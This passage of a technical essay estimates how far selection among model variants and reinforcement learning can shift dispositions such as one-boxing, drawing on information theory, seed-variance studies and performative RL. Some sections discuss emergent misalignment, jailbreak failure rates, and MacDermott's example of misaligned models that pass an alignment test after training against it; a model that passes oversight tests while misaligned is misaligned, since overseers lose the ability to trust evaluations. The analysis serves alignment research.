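| Release gate, 9 in 10 pass | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | 9.74 | 5.47 |

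The total of about 5.5 bits assumes that every score is free of noise and that later training preserves what earlier choices selected, so the true figure is probably lower. More than half of the 5.5 bits comes from the post-training sweep, and less than 3% comes from the release gate, the decision outsiders are most likely to hear about.

The table omits choices of recipe. Ten ablations with two options each would take another 10 bits to specify, but at 0.28 bits each, they would shift the distribution of recipes by at most 2.8 bits. How much of that shift carries over to the large model depends on whether the ingredients affect it as they affected the small models.

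### How much information reinforcement learning receives

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a grader marks each attempt, called an episode, as a pass or a fail, which provides at most one bit on average. The essay *bits per sample* gives the amount as −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p), where p is the pass rate. This is one bit when the model passes half the time, 0.47 at a pass rate of 90% and 0.08 at 1%. The 90% figure is higher than the 0.15 bits from a gate with the same pass rate because the gate's figure covers only models that passed, while the episode figure also includes the rare failures, which are much more informative.

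In September 2025, John Schulman used this ceiling to explain a result in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. In his team's mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning worked as well with even the smallest standard add-on as with the full model. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model could receive at most about 320,000 bits. The add-on had 3 million adjustable numbers, more than enough to store that information. By the same count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million training episodes.

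The proof uses the fact that each training update multiplies a direction by a number. The direction depends only on the model and its own output, while the number depends on the reward, so any information about what the grader rewards must come through the number. An update can therefore change billions of weights while carrying only one bit of information about the task.

The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) gives a tighter limit for a toy problem in which each question has one correct answer. Attempts that give the same answer must get the same mark, so K attempts at a question provide at most log2(K+1) bits in total. For 32 attempts that is about 5 bits, which would lower the limit from 320,000 bits to roughly 50,000.

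The invented release process took 9.7 bits to specify. The upper limit on the bits reinforcement learning can contribute is thousands of times higher under the toy limit for Schulman's run, and more than half a million times higher for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Developers may grade just as many answers when they choose a model, but the choice discards most of the information in the grades. A team that tests 16 variants on 1,000 questions each collects 16,000 grades and uses them to make one 4-bit choice.

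Other training signals carry more information. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that pretraining provides up to 16 bits per token early on and about 3 later. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, and perhaps less than one per million on the longest tasks. Developers can also exceed the one-bit limit by using graded scores or marking separate steps. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes training on fuller feedback, such as a program's error messages or a judge's comments.

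### Why more information need not mean more pressure on a trait

A model may learn far less than these ceilings allow. Thinking Machines points out that a model that fails every attempt gets the same mark each time, so it learns nothing however many episodes it completes. Ord adds that a model may not make good use of the information it does receive.

The change training makes to a model can also be very small. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on school-level maths problems by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. The run involved 90,000 attempts, which supplied up to 90,000 bits of reward. The model reached 91% accuracy, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the untrained score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. In a run on harder problems, a 13-number update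 raised the average score across six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, so an update this small may work less well on a task that is new to the model.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also distinguish the search from its result. Their guarantee of performance on new problems depends on how many bits describe the final update, however much computation went into finding it. They first train a large update, then train a far smaller one to imitate it. The small updates kept 84–97% of the performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Evidently, a few hundred bits can change behaviour a lot when they specify the right change.

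The content of the bits matters at least as much as their number. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten steps, although it supplies so little information. Its explanation, which it labels speculative, is that each reward concerns exactly the task at hand, whereas most of what a model learns in pretraining has little to do with that task. It adds that a few bits are enough only when the starting model is already close to the desired behaviour.

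The same reasoning applies to dispositions such as one-boxing. The 320,000 bits in Schulman's example concern which maths answers are correct, so they affect one-boxing only if whatever improves the answers also changes how the model treats predictors. If half the variants one-boxed, a gate that tested for one-boxing directly could remove every two-boxer with a single bit. None of the documented release decisions includes such a gate, but the example shows that a count of bits means little unless the estimator knows which behaviour the score measures.

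Training and selection can be compared by measuring how far each changes a distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses pass-or-fail training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the ideal result approaches the starting model's distribution of answers with the failing ones filtered out. If the model initially solved a problem a quarter of the time, the change for that problem in this ideal case is 2 bits, however many attempts training took. Without the penalty, infinitely many distributions of answers earn the maximum reward, and training may settle on one that is much further from the start.

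Equal divergences can have different effects, even when measured on a common scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised against an imperfect score and tracked a second score that stood in for what people wanted. The second score followed a differently shaped curve under best-of-n selection than under reinforcement learning. So an estimator cannot convert bits of selection into bits of training at a fixed rate, even when both use the same score.

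## How far those bits can move a disposition

No documented release decision used a score for how a model treats predictors, so if selection changes that disposition, the change is a by-product. Similarly, when breeders choose hens by the number of eggs they lay, the size of the eggs also changes, because the two traits vary together. The size of the by-product depends on how far the winner's score is above the average, how closely the unscored trait follows the score, and how much the candidates differ in that trait.

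### The expected shift

Let S be a variant's score and T its trait. Express both in standard deviations from the average of all the variants the training process could produce, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the average trait rises in a straight line with the score, then

T = ρS + a remainder unrelated to S.

A developer who chooses by S alone gets a remainder that averages zero, so

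expected shift in T = ρ × expected S of the winner.

For a pick, the expected S of the winner is the expected maximum of n draws. If scores are normally distributed and n = 16, this is 1.77, so a correlation of 0.1 between score and disposition gives an expected shift in the disposition of 1.77 × 0.1, or about 0.18 standard deviations. For a gate, the expected S is the average score of the models that pass.

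| Choice | Expected score of the winner | Shift at ρ = 0.1 | Shift at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Best of 4 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Best of 16 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Gate passing 9 in 10 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gate passing 1 in 2 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Gate passing 1 in 16 | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

A shift of 0.18 standard deviations is small. If variants one-box 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the winner should one-box 60.9% of the time on average. The proportional effect is larger for rare dispositions. If 2.3% of variants lie more than two standard deviations above the average, 3.4% of winners will.

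Adding candidates does little to make up for a weak correlation between the score and the trait. At ρ = 0.1, shifting the trait by one standard deviation would require a winner that scored ten standard deviations above average, which would take roughly 10^23 candidates. If the score measured the trait itself, four candidates would be enough. Estimating the correlation well is therefore more important than knowing the exact number of candidates.

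The correlation is hard to measure because an estimate from 16 variants has a standard error of about 0.25, far too large to distinguish 0.1 from zero or even determine the sign. The straight-line assumption can also fail among the highest scorers, for instance if they got their scores by exploiting a bug in the test.

For the invented release process, which has 9.7 bits across five stages, the expected scores in the second column add up to 4.8. The total shift would be 0.48 standard deviations if every stage's score had the same 0.1 correlation with the trait and the trait varied equally among the candidates at each stage. The real figure is probably lower, because the trait surely varies less among late checkpoints of one run than among separate runs, and a maths benchmark and a user vote could push it in opposite directions.

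### A limit for any way of choosing

The formula assumes a particular rule, which is to take the highest score. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a limit that holds for any rule. Their subject is an analyst who computes many estimates from one dataset and then decides which to report. On average, the reported estimate differs from its true value by at most

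σ√(2I).

Here σ describes how widely each estimate varies. The proof requires that extreme values be no more common than in a normal distribution with that spread. I, which Russo and Zou call information usage, is the mutual information, in nats, between the analyst's choice and the values of the estimates. It is zero if the choice is independent of the values.

The same mathematics applies when a developer chooses among variants drawn from one training process, with each variant's trait replacing the estimate. If the developer chose the best of 16 by the trait itself, the information I would be ln 16, or 2.77 nats. The limit on the shift would be 2.35 standard deviations, and the actual shift would be 1.77. If the developer keeps the top m₀ of m candidates, the limit is σ√(2 ln(m/m₀)), or 1.18 standard deviations times the square root of the number of bits, so doubling the limit takes four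 times as many bits.

Only information about the trait counts towards I. Russo and Zou illustrate this with researchers who keep the biological markers that vary most and then report those markers' average levels. In normally distributed data, a sample's average is independent of its variance, so this filter introduces no bias, however strict it is. Similarly, choosing a checkpoint by its score on a benchmark unrelated to one-boxing does not bias the choice towards or against one-boxing.

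When score and trait are jointly normal with correlation ρ, at most a fraction ρ² of the information in the choice can be about the trait. At ρ = 0.1, that is at most 1% of the 2.77 nats, which lowers the limit on how far the choice can move the trait from 2.35 to 0.24 standard deviations, not far above the 0.18 from the formula.

Choosing partly at random further reduces how far selection can move the trait. A developer who picks at random from the top four of 16 checkpoints uses 2 bits of selection on the score, instead of the 4 used by picking the top scorer. Choosing among the finalists by personal preference has the same effect, as long as that preference is unrelated to both the score and the trait.

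The limit covers only departures from what one would have expected of each variant in advance. If a team already knows that recipe A produces more one-boxing than recipe B and always picks A, its choice is predictable and has no information usage in this sense, but the trait still shifts by the full difference between the recipes. The limit is therefore better suited to choices among seeds than to choices among recipes.

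### What noise does to the shift

A score based on a limited number of questions or votes is partly luck. Its reliability is the share of its variance that would recur if someone measured the same variants again. Luck is unrelated to the trait, so it multiplies the correlation by the square root of the reliability. If half the variance is luck, a correlation of 0.1 becomes 0.07, and choosing the best of 16 variants shifts the trait by 0.12 standard deviations instead of 0.18.

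A test's reliability can be found by splitting the test in two and correlating the halves. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 20 answers from each model to each prompt, compared the odd-numbered answers with the even-numbered ones, and used the result to remove sampling noise from their correlations. The correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides a measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An estimate of a shift should correct only for noise in the trait measurement and not for noise in the score, because the developer chose using the noisy score.

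Scores also move as training continues. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of models with 1 billion weights on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of its scores over the final checkpoints, divided by their mean. They also trained ten models that differed in their starting weights and ten that differed in data order. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also varied more between starting weights (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). A team that can't repeat a training run can therefore use the checkpoints it already has to estimate roughly how much scores would vary between such runs.

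They compare this noise with a benchmark's signal, which is the largest gap between any two models' scores divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise was 6.6 for ARC Challenge but only 1.2 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These ratios come from models trained on 25 different bodies of text. Variants of a single model would usually score closer together, which would lower the ratio.

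On a 30-task average, averaging scores over several late checkpoints raised the share of pairs of training datasets that ranked in the same order on small models as on large ones from 68.9% to 71.3%. For a developer choosing among runs, it would also make the score more reliable, which would slightly strengthen any unintended selection on a correlated trait.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variance between training runs of one recipe was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually quote as their error bar. The runs differed only in their seed, which set the data order and the starting values of a LoRA adapter. Someone comparing recipes has to treat these differences as noise, but a developer who picks the best run is selecting among them, along with any dispositions that go with them.

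### How much variants differ

Choosing among checkpoints can shift a disposition only as far as the checkpoints differ. By some measures, models trained with different random seeds differ very little. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss (the model's average prediction error) of a 300-million-weight model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 over five runs with different starting weights and data orders. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order produced nearly as much variation as changing both.

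Models from training runs with nearly equal loss can still behave differently. Chang and colleagues built 150 models with 1 billion weights each. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, then applied safety training to each resulting model with two different seeds. Each final model answered 3,212 prompts that wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. The intervals around these shares are wide; the one for the dataset runs from 12% to 70%.

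On one dataset, a single model's failure rate was typically 3.44 percentage points from the long-run average. The averages for the 25 datasets had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Combined with the variance shares, these figures give a rough conversion into percentage points for the best of 16.

| What differs among the 16 candidates | Approximate standard deviation of failure rate | Shift if the score has correlation 0.1 | Shift if the score is the failure rate itself |
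|---|---|---|---|
| Seed of the safety training | 2.1 points | 0.4 points | 3.7 points |
| Pretraining run as well | 3.4 points | 0.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Dataset as well | 4.9 points | 0.9 points | 8.7 points |

The conversion is rough because the shares are corrected for the automatic judge's errors and the percentage points are not. The judge missed many refusals, giving an average failure rate of 53%, compared with 28% in an audit. The safety-training seed also changed only the order of the examples, so a developer who varies the data or the learning rate would probably have more to choose from than the first row suggests.

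The pattern of failures depended much more on the pretraining run than on the safety-training seed. Two models from the same run with different safety-training seeds failed on nearly the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984. The average was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same dataset and 0.779 for models trained on different datasets. The most effective jailbreak template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a run and in 27% of pairs that shared only a dataset. A team that produces all its variants from one base model therefore has almost no variation of this kind to choose from.

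Other work finds a similar spread in overall safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, five times each per dataset, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests they fulfilled. In the widest case, the share ranged from 0.73 with one seed to 0.82 with another. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this range implies a standard deviation of about 4 points. This is probably an overestimate, because it comes from the widest case and because repeated tests of one unchanged model also gave different results.

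Much larger differences between seeds can appear when training pushes a model towards bad behaviour. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) tested this on 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds and three with only one. On a ten-point alignment scale, the insecure-code version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points below the secure-code version with one seed and 2.06 points below with the other. These results suggest that seeds matter a good deal, but two seeds per model are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely.

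The choice of checkpoint made a clearer difference. Seven of the runs became misaligned, and five of these had an earlier checkpoint with at least 90% of the coding skill and no significant misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, before its alignment fell sharply. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the best coding score would tend to get a later, misaligned one. A developer who also tested for alignment could avoid most of the misalignment while losing little coding skill.

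Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning, hoping to find solutions that were equally good at the task but better aligned. They found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is compatible with the result from Schreiber and Goldstein, whose early checkpoints had stopped slightly short of the full skill. A developer who insists on the best task score may find that all the remaining candidates share the same disposition.

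#### Variation in decision theory

Candidate checkpoints may vary even less in the trait that matters here. The LessWrong forum post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that the leading models of early 2026 all chose one box in Newcomb's problem. If a developer's candidates also all give the same answer, their standard deviation on this question is zero, and choosing among them cannot shift it.

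Variants that all one-box might still differ, though, in how accurate the predictor must be for them to do so, or in how they treat less familiar cases. The post also covers the Smoking Lesion, in which smoking is harmless but people with a certain cancer-causing lesion tend to smoke. CDT recommends smoking, while the simplest form of EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. The models chose to smoke, so their answers don't consistently follow either simple theory.

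DTBench, a benchmark of reasoning about such problems, offers a finer measure. Epoch AI describes 407 questions that have correct answers and another 130 that probe a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. The attitude questions don't count towards a model's score, so someone making an estimate could use them to measure the trait and use the capability questions to stand in for the score a developer selects on. However, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, so good variants of a model at that level can hardly differ on them.

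In a December 2024 paper mentioned in the LessWrong post, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher scores on Chatbot Arena and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were more likely to one-box. This is some evidence that score and trait are correlated, but putting that correlation straight into the formula would be a mistake. It describes models from different companies and of very different ability, whereas one developer's variants are usually close in ability.

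The correlation can be much weaker among the candidates for one release than across all models. Suppose it were 0.8 across all models. If one developer's variants had a tenth of the spread in ability but scattered around the trend as widely as models in general do, the correlation among them would be about 0.13. Variants that share a base model might well scatter less, which would raise it.

### Accumulation over generations

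Small shifts could add up if each generation of models inherits part of the previous one's shift. If a fraction r of the existing shift survives into each new generation and selection there adds a further shift s, the total approaches s/(1 − r). With s at about 0.18 standard deviations, the total stays at 0.18 if nothing survives. If half survives, it reaches 0.26 after two generations and 0.31 after three, then levels off near 0.35. If 90% survives, it reaches 1.15 after ten generations and levels off near 1.8.

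This assumes that every generation offers fresh variation and that developers keep using scores with the same correlation. It also treats r as fixed, which is doubtful even when one model descends directly from another, because whether a disposition survives further training can depend on superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that became misaligned through narrow fine-tuning and then seemed to recover after only a few good examples. The paper traces most of this quick recovery to a difference in response length. Once the lengths were matched, the models could again be led through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

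Some traits of a base model survive post-training very well. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.984 between models from a single run, which shows that a new safety-training seed barely changes which jailbreaks work. Zhang and colleagues could also use a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterward. If a developer chooses among midtraining runs and then post-trains the winner, much of what it selected may well reach users.

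#### When the next model is pretrained afresh

A new pretraining run inherits no weights, so the next model can't inherit traits that belonged to one particular run. Even repeating the run brings back little of them. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more with its original seed, data and starting weights, so the runs could differ only in hardware, software and small changes in the order of calculations. The jailbreak patterns of models built on these reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another and with those of models built on the original, compared with 0.985 for models that shared a run and 0.814 for unrelated runs on the same data. Reusing the seed therefore recovered less than a fifth of the extra similarity that comes from sharing a run. Dispositions such as one-boxing may behave differently from jailbreak patterns, but the result suggests that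 r is close to zero for whatever selection among seeds achieved.

The recipe does carry over, so if a developer picks a dataset partly because of a score that correlates with one-boxing, the next model can train on the same dataset and acquire the same tendency. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the dataset accounted for about half of the variance in failure rates. If the score reflected the dataset and the other source of variance equally, a reasonable guess is that half of the shift from selection would survive the first fresh pretraining.

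The part of a shift that carries over to the next model belongs to the recipe, which the developer keeps, so it would not halve again in later generations. If 49% of every 0.18 shift persists this way, the total after ten generations is about 0.96 standard deviations, and the fixed-r model's figure of 0.35 is much too low. Reaching 0.96 would require the developer to keep finding new recipe choices with the same correlation, and the old choices to keep having the same effect in larger models.

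An old model may also influence a new one through data, if the developer trains the new model on answers that the old one wrote, which is a form of distillation. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which misalignment passed from one model to another in this way. So an estimator who hears that a model was "trained from scratch" should ask where its post-training data came from before setting r to zero.

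### Validating against a test and training against it

So far the trait has been a by-product. Selection can be much more powerful when developers test for the trait they want, as alignment evaluations try to do. In March 2025 Matt MacDermott, lead author of the 2023 work on causal graphs and decision theories, argued that using a test this way is fundamentally different from training against the test.

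In his example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that has the goals its developers intend. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But the test is easy to get around, because for every misaligned model that fails, there is another misaligned model with only slightly different weights that passes.

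If the developer adds a penalty to the training objective for failing the test, training will tend to move a failing model to the nearest one that passes, which is still misaligned. MacDermott expects the chance that the final model is aligned to stay at about 10%. He considers this likely but not certain, because the penalty could also change training in other ways.

Now suppose the developer trains without the penalty, tests the finished model, and, if it fails, throws it away and tries another idea chosen at random from the list, until a model passes. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and 9 from each group pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

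He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so passers-by can look up the translation before they reach him. The test picks out French speakers in the first case but hardly does in the second.

The shift formula gives the same 50%. The gate passes 18% of models, which is 2.5 bits of selection, and the correlation between passing and being aligned is 0.62. This case differs from a benchmark that happens to have a correlation of 0.1 with one-boxing because its correlation is higher, not because of the number of bits.

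MacDermott accepts that the real figures may be much worse. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, passing raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. With pass rates of 80% and 40%, for example, the correlation between passing and being aligned would be just 0.08. Passing three such tests would multiply the odds by eight and raise the chance to 7.5%, if the tests' errors are independent.

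#### Ideas that fail together

One reader objected that the ideas on the list are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Alignment may be easy, so that most of them work, or hard, so that almost none do. In an extreme case, there might be a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes the test would always end up with one that passes, whether or not the ideas work. The chance that this model is aligned would be 10%, the same as without the test.

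In this case, the number of earlier failures is important evidence. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. After one earlier failure the chance is 10%, and after two it is about 1%. A developer who reports only that the released model passed leaves out the number of failures, which outsiders most need to know.

#### When repeated validation becomes training

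MacDermott's calculation requires each new attempt to be a fresh draw. In practice, developers use what they learn from a model's failure to decide what to try next, and they often aim for the highest possible score instead of stopping at the first model that passes. If they make small changes to the failed model until it passes, they are using the test as a training signal, and they are likely to reach the same nearby misaligned model that training would have found.

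He grants the point but thinks the difference in degree is large, because machine-learning developers routinely choose among models on a validation set and overfit to it far less than to the training data. The bit counts in his example support this. Each verdict provides at most 0.68 bits, so a team that tests 50 models gets at most 34 bits about how to pass, while Schulman's reinforcement-learning run could receive 320,000. A search with so little guidance has less opportunity to find a narrow loophole. But if passing models lie close to every failing one, as MacDermott assumes, a few bits may be enough to find one.

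What a developer does after a failure therefore matters more than whether it calls the test "validation". Discarding the model and drawing another idea at random preserves the 50%. Studying the failure and changing the training to address its cause optimizes somewhat for passing the test, and adjusting the model until the result improves does so much more. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-6.2 Astra descends from the rejected GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell which of these approaches its second attempt resembled.

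Russo and Zou's analysis suggests two precautions. The developer can keep part of the evidence independent of everything that guided its choices and use it once at the end, so that the final score has no selection bias. If it has to consult the same test many times, it can add random noise to each result, which limits the bias even when nobody can describe how the team makes its decisions. But noise also makes it harder for the developer to select the better model.

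## Which policy training favours and which policy selection favours

Training compares acts and selection compares whole variants of the model, so they can favour opposite behaviour, as they did in the dollar version of Newcomb's problem. When this happens, whether selection can override training depends on how the predictor's response reaches the model and how far training has already gone.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

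Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Bell and colleagues study Newcomblike decision processes, in which both can also depend on the agent's policy.

One of their examples is a self-driving test car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. Careful driving may do better in this trial because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if a company then makes its whole fleet careful, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of it, and journeys become much longer than in the trial. This response counts against careful driving, so a score that includes such responses need not favour the gentler policy.

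The learners in their analysis are value-based. Such a learner keeps an estimate, Q(a | s), of the future reward from taking act a in state s, and it increasingly takes the act with the highest estimate. The true value, q_π(a | s), is the expected reward from that act when the environment responds to policy π and the agent follows π afterwards. A policy π is strongly ratifiable on a set of states if, in each of those states s,

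every act a with π(a | s) > 0 maximises q_π(a | s).

The policy enters this condition twice, since it determines both which acts the agent takes and how much each act is worth.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, the policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable on every state that the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem has two conditions:

- The learner becomes greedy, so the chance that it takes an act with a clearly lower estimate than the best one falls to zero.
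- Its estimates become accurate, so if its policy converges, each Q approaches the true q for that policy.

If the learner converged to a policy that sometimes takes an inferior act, its estimates would come to show that the act is inferior. A greedy learner would then stop taking it, so the policy would not have converged. The second condition holds for standard methods that store their estimates in a table, such as Q-learning and SARSA, if the learner keeps trying every act, its learning rates are suitable, and the environment's response changes continuously with the policy.

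### The Newcomb calculation

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. Against a policy that one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

As with the dollar amounts, the only strongly ratifiable policy is p = 0. It earns 5, while p = 1 earns 10.

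| Variant's p | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | Variant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 13 | 9 |

Two-boxing scores 5 points more than one-boxing in every row, so a training update based on comparing the two acts lowers p. But a developer who compares the variants' scores in the last column picks the one with p = 0.8.

Philosophers sometimes judge decision theories in the second way. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes measuring a theory by how well a population would do if some intervention, such as education, made everyone follow it. This measure applies to the rule an agent follows rather than to any single act, just as a developer's score applies to a variant.

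### What a policy gradient leaves out

The theorem covers learners that assign values to acts, and the paper leaves other kinds for later work. Developers of language models mostly use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights directly so that acts with high rewards become more likely. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. PPO, a common choice for language models, is based on the same mathematics.

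Let r₁ be the average reward for one-boxing and r₂ the average reward for two-boxing, both of which depend on p. The policy's value is p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂, and the product rule gives its slope:

slope = (r₁ − r₂) + (p × dr₁/dp + (1 − p) × dr₂/dp).

The first bracket compares the two acts with the contents of the boxes held fixed, and it equals −5 in the Newcomb example. The second bracket is the effect of the predictor's response. Each act's reward rises by 10 as p goes from 0 to 1, so this bracket equals 10 and the full slope is −5 + 10 = +5.

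REINFORCE estimates only the first bracket. It multiplies the reward of each attempt by the direction that would make the same act more likely, then averages the results. This estimate is correct in an ordinary environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the environment's terms drop out of the derivation because they do not contain the policy's parameters, and the proof in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) relies on the same assumption for both rewards and transitions. Newcomb's problem violates this assumption. The omitted term is twice as large as the one REINFORCE estimates and has the opposite sign, so REINFORCE lowers p where the full gradient would raise it.

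Many training methods for language models compare several attempts at the same question, but this doesn't restore the missing term. Suppose a model makes several attempts with the opaque box full, one-boxing in half of them and two-boxing in the other half. One-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 15, which are 2.5 below and 2.5 above the average. If the box is empty, they earn 0 and 5, again 2.5 below and 2.5 above the average. Subtracting the average removes exactly the part of the reward that depends on the prediction.

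#### Stable policies and optimal policies

Research on performative reinforcement learning, which studies environments that change when someone deploys a policy, draws a similar distinction. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) call a policy performatively stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment the first produces. In a problem with one state, such as Newcomb's, this is the same as being strongly ratifiable. They show that repeatedly optimising against the current environment and taking single gradient steps both converge to a stable policy. Their proofs require that the environment not react too sharply to changes in the policy, and the objective includes an added term that keeps the policy from changing abruptly.

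A performatively optimal policy is one that earns the most after the environment responds to it. Chen and Huang (2025) point out in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods all aim at stable policies, which can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount. The Newcomb example is an extreme case. A policy that one-boxes with probability p could gain 5p by switching to two-boxing while the boxes stay as they are, so its distance from stability is 5p. It earns 5 + 5p and the optimum is 10, so its distance from the optimum is 5(1 − p). The two distances add up to 5, so a learner can get closer to stability only by moving away from the optimum.

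Chen and Huang's own method estimates the full gradient by comparing the total rewards of two slightly different policies after the environment has responded to each. With p = 0.49 and p = 0.51, the totals are 7.45 and 7.55, and dividing the difference by 0.02 gives the correct slope of +5. This comparison is a choice between variants on a very small scale. Chen and Huang prove that the method reaches the optimum in a reasonable number of steps if the environment responds smoothly and a term that rewards randomness outweighs the environment's response. Each estimate requires the environment to react to at least two policies, which would be slow and expensive if the environment were the public.

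In tasks with many steps, learners can also stop before reaching a stable policy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes global stability, where no other policy would earn more in the current environment, from local stability, which weights each state by how often the current policy reaches it. He constructs a problem in which a learner can achieve exact local stability even though every mixture of policies falls well short of global stability. A model could therefore finish training with a non-ratifiable habit in situations its own behaviour kept it from encountering.

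### What is left to select after convergence

Selection cannot produce one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if training has converged for every candidate, with enough exploration to satisfy the theorem. Every candidate then has a ratifiable policy, so they all two-box and score 5, and adding more candidates or more bits of selection does not change the result.

Some problems have several ratifiable policies, and there selection still has something to do. In Bell and colleagues' coordination game, the agent meets an opponent who draws from the same policy. Both receive 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If the policy chooses a with probability x, choosing a earns 2x and choosing b earns 1 − x. There are three strongly ratifiable policies:

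| Policy | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Always a | 2 |
| Always b | 1 |
| a with probability 1/3 | 2/3 |

Training raises x if it starts above 1/3 and lowers it if it starts below, so runs end at one of the two pure policies. If the starting values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third of the runs would end at b. A developer who trained four variants to convergence and kept the highest scorer would get one that plays a unless all four had ended at b. These two bits of selection would cut the chance of getting b from 1/3 to 1/81, but the developer could only choose among policies that training produces.

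In other problems, training and selection don't conflict. Death in Damascus is a puzzle in which Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and waits there. Staying in Damascus or fleeing to Aleppo with equal probability gives the agent the best chance of surviving, and is also the only strongly ratifiable policy. An estimator should therefore work out which policies are ratifiable in a given situation before assuming that training and selection disagree.

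#### Where variation survives

Variation in p can survive if training stops early. Suppose one adjustable number sets the log-odds of one-boxing. The average REINFORCE update to that number is then proportional to −5p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, because the model rarely tries the less likely act. With small steps, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about seven times as much training as lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1, and lowering it from 0.99 to 0.5 takes about eight times as much. Variants that start with slightly different values of p could therefore still differ when the developer compares them, even though training lowers p in all of them.

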